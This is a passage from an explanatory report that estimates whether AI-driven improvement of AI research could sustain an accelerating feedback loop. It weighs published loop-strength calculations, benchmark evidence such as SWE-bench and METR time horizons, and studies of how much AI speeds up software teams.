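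The same condition can be stated more conveniently: the acceleration sustains itself if the loop strength is above one. The loop strength is the percentage gain in AI capability that returns after one trip round the feedback loop for each one percent put in. Here it is about 0.57, which is 0.4 divided by 1 − 0.3, where 0.3 is the direct effect. Because the loop strength is calculated by multiplying the effects of the steps, one weak step is enough to break the loop. If models improved at everything except what researchers need help with, the loop strength would be zero.

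Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capability, or skill at improving AI algorithms, from broad capability, or usefulness in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop. AI could therefore get better and better at optimising algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere improved at an ordinary pace, for example because developers lacked training data for other kinds of work. They think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term. This acceleration would show up first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

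An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double, because the other process would need as much as before. Some algorithms are also close to a limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can't become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt. Loop strength could therefore be above one this year and fall below one the next.

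Money also creates feedback loops. More capable models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which developers spend on chips and data to build better models. These loops already exist, but the authors leave them out of their calculation because they expect the larger of these loops to be slower. A full estimate would therefore be somewhat higher than theirs.

### The calculation behind "not currently strong enough"

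To quantify the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model so that models from different years can be compared. They multiply three quantities.

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency for each percent of growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, meaning that each year developers needed about a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. Staff numbers at leading companies and the supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about one.

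The next factor is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. Among past models, each 1 percent increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 0.065 points on the index. The paper assumes that a 1 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, so gaining one point takes about 15 percent more efficiency.

They found almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, the effect of a point on research itself, so they work out how large it would have to be. To gain a point, developers need about 15 percent more efficiency. With a return of one, research effort must rise by 15 percent to keep up the same rate of progress. The loop can supply that increase on its own only if each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition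 if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

The paper roughly estimates the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a survey Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company's technical staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. The corresponding loop strength is just under 0.6.

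Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. But they also believe that each point is now worth more than it used to be. If so, spreading the gain evenly across the points from the past year and a half would tend to understate the loop's current strength. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 percent, which is over the threshold.

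The answer is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper uses an older estimate of threefold a year, though it also lists a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI of tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Different values in the paper's formula give the following loop strengths.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 index points | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
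|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The figures of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey earlier in 2026. Changing one input while holding the rest fixed is only a rough test, but it shows that the question is still largely open. The loop already sustains itself under the most favourable pair of published figures, but would have to be seven times stronger to do so under the least favourable pair.

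In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means its current strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. He refers readers to the same model. With the threefold figure for algorithms, AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That is near the low end of what METR's technical workers reported and far below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

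Much of the gap between "less than twice as strong" and "5 to 10 times" could thus depend on how far one trusts people's reports of their own productivity. It is reasonable to discount those reports. Even if an engineer's output really did rise fourfold, the whole research process would not become four times as productive, because experiments still need computing power.

Naam's multiple measures how far the loop is from the threshold, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast of when the loop might get there. If the loop's strength doubled every year, a fivefold gap would close in a little over two years and a tenfold gap in a little over three, but neither would ever close if the strength had stopped rising. He expects very rapid AI progress without an explosion any time soon, though he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

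### More AI researchers or better ones

In the models so far, many weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that this can't be right for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

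He divides AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research it can do on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks using almost no computing power, but further progress still depends on people finishing the rest. When capability improves alone, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, with no additional AI researchers to do them.

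Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed one. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, since no one has published a list of all the tasks in AI research. He combines the growth in METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. He estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. His estimate of the capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

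The task lengths come from 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI systems, rather than from a record of how AI researchers spend their time. If real research contains more very long projects than METR's tests do, the estimated capability return is too high. But it has some room to fall. With Tadepalli's lowest value for the spread of task lengths and his other inputs unchanged, it would still be about 1.4.

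He then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of values drawn from the published ranges, and 49 percent produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges he chose to span the existing estimates. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affected the result most. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth produced one.

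This is consistent with a current loop strength of 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been while AI did part of the work. Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually lead to an explosion if they continued, with AI doing an ever larger share of the work. A loop that is too weak to run away now can become strong enough later, as AI takes on the tasks that slow down the rest.

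His model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But it also treats AI judgement much better than that of the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency, and it assumes that AI never automates every task. Both simplifications could cause the model to miss a way for an explosion to happen.

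### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that the intelligence of self-improving systems would grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. He also doubts the claim because good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks hold back progress, physical limits restrict growth, and intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the resources behind it.

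He is right about the burden of proof in Good's case. His objection is weaker against the claim that a loop could exceed a strength of one for a while. Published estimates of the return to research fall both above and below one, so neither an acceleration nor a slowdown would be an extraordinary finding. The objection is still strong against anyone who expects the acceleration to continue as ability multiplies many times over, because nobody has data from that range.

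### Ideas that get harder to find

The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling as it did in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

The models already account for this effect through β, so a falling output per researcher does not settle whether a loop would run away. That depends on the return to research effort, which is the percentage improvement in technology for each percent of growth in effort. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so the return was around 5. If machines could have supplied all that effort, and nothing else had been scarce, each round of progress would have produced more than enough research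 effort for the next. For the economy as a whole, the return is below one because research effort has grown faster than productivity.

AI software seems to lie between these cases. Tadepalli collects earlier estimates of the return by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, based on the history of different kinds of programs.

| Kind of software | Estimate by | Central estimate | Range |
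|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. These figures also rest on the assumption that labour is the only research input. If growth in computing power caused part of the past progress, the return to labour alone is lower, and AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the table suggests.

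The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Rising costs make an explosion less likely than constant costs would, but the example of chips shows that they don't rule one out.

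### Whether labour can replace computing power

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies most strongly to experiments, because AI could add a huge number of researchers without adding the chips that experiments need. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work apart from final training runs.

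In economics, the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. Suppose labour and experimental computing power start with equal weight in AI research, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. A standard formula gives these results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research output from 100 times the labour |
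|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double research output. Whenever σ is below one, adding labour can raise output only up to a ceiling, and the loop strength falls towards zero as computing power becomes the limiting factor. If σ is one or higher, there is no ceiling, but a large increase in labour still produces a much smaller increase in research.

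The evidence doesn't show which row applies. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divided their spending as the relative prices of labour and computing power changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Tadepalli reports that they range from no substitution to easy substitution. A major uncertainty is whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Better researchers can save computing power by choosing and designing small experiments well, but they can't save much if only full-scale tests are informative.

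Some evidence suggests that certain algorithmic improvements deliver their full benefit only with a lot of computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for pretraining had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If AI researchers discovered such improvements while the supply of chips stood still, developers could not make full use of them until they had bought more chips.

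Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which companies would randomly vary the labour and computing power they give research teams. A cheaper version would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both.

### Physical limits and slow returns to computing power

Physical limits justify Thorstad's doubt that acceleration can last, but as with any S-curve, they don't show when the slowdown will come. Software could also still improve even if chip production is limited. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a loop in which AI takes over all of AI development and improves the software that runs on existing chips. Software has had plenty of room to improve in the past. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computation needed to train a model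 to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700.

The remaining objection is that intelligence grows slowly with the resources behind it. In games such as chess, each equal gain in playing strength has required multiplying computing power. In a reply to Good published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, a computer scientist found it very plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after time T grows like T·log T, only slightly faster than linear growth.

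One difficulty with the comparison is the choice of scale. Ord observes that chess ratings are logarithmic. Computers' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Diminishing returns on one reasonable scale can therefore be steady or increasing returns on another.

The calculation with the capabilities index avoids this problem because the scale cancels out when the elasticities are multiplied. It also accounts for the slow return to computing power, since each additional point requires 15 percent more efficiency. The objection then becomes a factual question about whether one more point makes AI research 15 percent more productive, and Thorstad and his opponents could both accept an answer to it.

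### How old the numbers are

METR found in a November 2026 study that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. All the estimates of loop strength above predate that study, and most use much older data.

| Estimate | Published | Main data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2024 | Language models from 2012 to 2023 |
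| Staff of AI companies grows 2- to 3-fold a year | 2025–2026 | 2022 to 2025 |
| 9 percent more research productivity per index point | September 2026 | Index scores and a staff survey from April 2026 |
| Loop must be 5 to 10 times stronger | September 2026 | Data available by September 2026 |
| Efficiency return of 1.07 | October 2026 | Prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and older training data |
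| Capability return of 3.45 | October 2026 | Time horizons since 2023, as METR published them in January 2026 |

Cunningham and colleagues, like Tadepalli, calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithms by the growth rate of research effort, which works only while progress is roughly steady. If progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed within a year, putting the new growth rate into this formula could give the wrong return. Cunningham and colleagues list as future work a method for measuring the return when growth is not steady.

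## How well AI writes software, and how much faster teams become

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends largely on how much AI helps the people who build AI. Programming is a good place to look for that help, because AI researchers need code to test almost any idea and their tools record the work in detail.

A programmer edits a copy of a project's files and saves the edits in small batches called commits. When a change is ready, the programmer submits a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read, question or reject. If they accept it, they merge the change into the main version of the project. From time to time the team packages that version, numbers it and offers it to users as a release. The project's files and their history make up its repository, which many teams keep on the website GitHub.

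### Repairing real bugs

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced what became the best-known test of AI programming, with 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem pairs a real report of a bug or a missing feature with the pull request in which a programmer resolved it.

A model receives the report and the project's files as they stood before the fix, and must edit the files. As Epoch AI explains, a program then runs two sets of tests on the edited files. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old files and passed after the programmer's fix, check whether the model fixed the problem. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after that fix, check whether the model broke anything else.

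In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems in SWE-bench. Researchers later moved to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had screened for unfair tests. The leading models of early 2025 solved 40 to 52 percent of those, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits to close to the maximum score within two years. The two sets are not equally hard, but that could explain only a small part of the rise.

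In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among the most capable models. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasons were contamination and test design. Contamination here means that some of the problems were in the models' training data, so the models could partly remember the answers. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the bug report never mentioned.

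That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had picked because models struggled with them. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16 percent of the full set. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent. A model that solved every fair problem and failed every faulty one would score at most 84 percent. To score much higher, a model must guess or remember what the faulty tests require, so gains above that level are poor evidence of programming skill.

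Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one programmers apply to each other. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches from three SWE-bench projects without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent, which shows how much such judgements vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. But the models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

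### How long a task AI can finish

SWE-bench problems are mostly small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. To compare models on longer work, METR estimates time horizons, and its tracker, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
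2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The people who set the times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

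The curve is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent, which makes k about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time. It would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about half a minute, although METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure reliability that high properly.

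The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons was wider still for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR estimated them at about 14 and a half hours and about one hour, respectively. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the whole exercise, notes that the 80 percent figures have improved at a similar rate but describe much shorter tasks. The 50 percent figure matters more if someone can easily check the result and run the agent again. But on tasks of about GPT-5's own horizon, the model always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third, so a second attempt would have been worthwhile only for the remaining third.

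| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January with a new set of tasks, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The last two values are METR results that Anthropic reported. The new tasks raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered its estimates for versions of GPT-4. Together, these changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so some of the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks METR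 uses.

METR found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted its data much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a set date. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven.

The series is hard to extend beyond early 2026. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as "nearly saturated". When an agent passes almost every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than most tasks in the set, so the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the agent's curve. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and it does not show whether progress has kept to its trend, sped up or slowed down.

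Newer models have made the difficulty worse. As of mid-August 2026, the latest model in the tracker's update log was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates a time horizon for a newer model, but on tasks the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning, so the estimate does not belong in METR's series. It had the same problem, since Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the analysis needed longer tasks to place it properly.

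Even a perfect set of long tasks would leave a gap between how AI performs on tests and how it performs at work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can score the answers, but real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and other people's preferences. METR found that agents did much worse when it graded their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

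### Trials with working programmers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers worked on their own long-established projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, so they couldn't skew the results by choosing AI for the easier tasks.

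Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Yet Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls that the participants thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown is now a dated result, since it concerned the tools of February to June 2025, which were much weaker than today's agents. The participants' misjudgement is still relevant because many later claims rest on programmers' estimates of their own speed.

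METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that, with AI, the returning programmers needed 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero.

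By then AI had become so popular that the experiment was no longer reliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they might be randomly barred from using AI on half their work. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50, which probably made people choosier. Others ran several agents at once and could no longer tell how long a single task had taken.

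If programmers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimates how much AI helps. METR therefore believes the true gain was probably larger than its raw figures, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. So its conclusion that AI had begun to speed programmers up rests partly on programmers' own reports, which the first trial had given good reason to distrust.

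Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave higher figures. They estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026. The first trial, in which programmers were slower with AI, was under way in March 2025. The two results could both be correct, because the survey covered different people doing different kinds of work and measured value rather than speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects that they had the results of its first trial in mind.

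### A company that set out to double its output

Company records can show what people did without relying on their own accounts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

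The company almost exactly met its goal. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These figures cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company during that time, such as new projects or pressure from management.

To separate the effect of AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change in their colleagues' output over the same months. This cancels out company-wide changes, such as everyone starting to split work into smaller pieces. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Only 12 percent came as a jump when a developer first used AI. The rest built up as people used the tools more, which could reflect practice,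 better models, or busy people using AI more.

Stricter methods give smaller estimates. When He and colleagues compared developers only with those who had not yet started using AI, the average gains were about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because the methods attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. There is good evidence that the effect is positive, but its size could be anything from modest to a near doubling.

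The developers do not seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if they had split their work into more pull requests. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how useful the added software was. AI helped much less with old code. Output rose by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by 12 percent in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

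The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to the tools and managers who wanted them used. He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, although gradual damage to the code might take longer to appear.

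### What Anthropic's figures mean

A self-improvement loop would first appear at AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code, its programming agent, came out in February 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

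The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes depends on what one counts. Company leaders have claimed 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experiments as well as finished code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, estimated that the share of merged lines was closer to 50 percent. Anthropic's later figure covers only merged lines. It is conservative in one respect, because the remaining 20 percent includes code that other programs generated automatically.

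Neither number measures how much faster the company works. If total output rises eightfold and Claude writes four-fifths of it, the remaining fifth is still 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. Most of Claude's code must therefore add to what people write rather than replace it. Its value depends on whether the company needed it. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that no one would otherwise have done.

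Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it does not reward staff for writing more lines. Many employees believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the time of the report. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged what counted as success.

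Kwa estimated how producing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. His simplest model is Y = C^β·R^(1−β), where Y is research output, C is code, R is all other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

If a company produces eight times as much code, its total output rises between 2.7-fold and 3-fold whether the elasticity of substitution between code and thinking is 0.5 or 2. Extra code would be of little use if research needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, but Kwa argues that researchers would then spend less time coding and more on other work. Each hour of coding would therefore have to yield far more for the company to reach the eightfold increase. With an elasticity of 0.5, code per hour would have to rise 23-fold. With an elasticity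 of 2, it would have to rise only about fivefold, but researchers would spend 83 percent of their time coding.

This argument assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. The second assumption is more doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, and AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate drops to about twofold. He also mentions tools that people at METR make only because they have become easy to build, such as a program that diagrams a project's tasks. His best guess is still about 2.5-fold, though some of his colleagues disagree.

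The pace of AI progress also depends on chips, so Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that progress rises with labour to the power 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would therefore raise the pace 1.77-fold. If that gain came over the same 16 points on the capabilities index that Cunningham and colleagues used, their formula would give a loop strength of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on how fast algorithms have improved. By this calculation, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code falls well short of what a loop would need to sustain its own acceleration.

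### From more code to a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of the whole path from writing code to releasing it. It combines the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compares what the two did next.

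One study distinguishes three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents edit files while the person works with them, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished change. Developers who used all three made 2.8 times as many commits, but the effect was very different at other stages.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
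|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks by a factor of about 13 from the top of the table to the bottom. It shrinks by a factor of 4.4 between lines and files alone, before any colleague has seen the work, because developers added far more lines to each file they touched. Some of those lines are probably useful, but AI also tends to write longer code, and people ask it for things they would never have written by hand.

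Once written, code still has to go through stages that depend on other people, such as review. A reviewer who can carefully read five changes a day gets little benefit from a queue of fifty. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next. In the standard formula, if the two start with equal weight and human effort is unchanged, ten times as much incoming code raises the next stage's output by 26 percent. Even an unlimited supply would raise it by no more than that.

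Suppose a new feature takes ten days of work: three to write the code, two to review it, and five to decide what to build and to test and release it. If AI cuts the writing from three days to a third of a day, the job takes about 7.3 days, and the team produces features 1.4 times as fast. If reviewers then need an extra day because the AI's code is longer, the team is only 1.2 times as fast as before. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the overall gain, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes only a sixth of a project's time, as the engineer Frederick Brooks estimated in the 1970s, even instant coding would make the project just 1.2 times as fast.

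Teams can also shorten the review queue by reviewing less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. The effect on quality is uncertain. He and colleagues saw no rise in reversed changes at their company, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites records of 22,000 developers compiled by the software firm Faros AI. Those developers got more done with AI, but bugs per developer, incidents per pull request and review time all grew several times faster than their output.

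Counting releases may understate the benefit, because a team that issues a new version every month would show no increase even if each version contained twice as many improvements. The study also excludes most software that companies write for internal use. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and other programs to see whether people got more out of the new software. The supply of new apps had increased overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. More of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. The apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

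The shrinkage can change, because each generation of tools has taken over more of the path to release. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent and interactive agents by 20 percent. Agents that can open a pull request, test it and respond to criticism could remove some of the human stages on which the elasticity of 0.25 depends. An AI company's own researchers also use its research code, so its loop doesn't depend on app-store customers, the weakest link in the consumer market.

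Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and it now has Claude read every proposed change before the company merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers had missed all of those bugs, so the result is an improvement on the old process. Claude might still miss bugs that people catch, and the test does not measure how many.

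## Large software projects

Besides fixing bugs and adding features, a machine that kept improving itself would need to design large systems, make their parts work together and keep them running for years. People have a mixed record at this. Software engineers have long raised the objection that a machine rewriting its own program will have the same trouble that skilled teams have in building large, reliable programs.

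In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, the software tester James Bach (2007) asked why we should expect a simple intelligence to do a good job of redesigning itself rather than a terrible one. He argued that a program that could take over from humanity would need an even better program to debug it, which would need a better one still, and so on. He predicted that technology would meet a "Complexity Barrier", where the energy and resources needed for further progress approach infinity.

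A test can be much simpler than the program it checks, because it only has to compare the program's answer with the right one. Bach's endless chain of debuggers therefore does not follow. His weaker claim, that complicated systems break more often and are harder to maintain, has far more support.

Keith Curtis, a former Microsoft programmer, made a more hopeful argument in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Software and the Singularity*. He thought computers were already fast enough for machine intelligence and lacked only the software. He reasoned that speed could not be the obstacle because no one had demonstrated reliable image recognition at any speed, even on small pictures. He made the same argument about self-driving cars in a 2009 book. According to The Kurzweil Library's *After the Software Wars* (2010), he held that the cameras, sensors and computers for them had existed for decades.

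Curtis was partly right. Better software did bring reliable image recognition a few years later, but programmers created it by training neural networks rather than writing it rule by rule. They used the graphics processors that Curtis had suggested adapting to AI. Hardware had been part of the problem too, because the single ordinary processor that he thought might be enough was not.

New Savanna's *Will the Real Singularity stand up* (2020) applies the work of Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and later explained why software development is slow. The essay argues that forty-five years after Brooks described that project's troubles, hardware had improved enormously but programmers were still "bumbling around in the dark". It says that a method that let programmers of medium ability write high-quality software would be "a real technological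 singularity". Curtis and this essay both treat software as the limit on the pace of progress, but neither argues that self-improving machines must fail.

### Brooks's arithmetic

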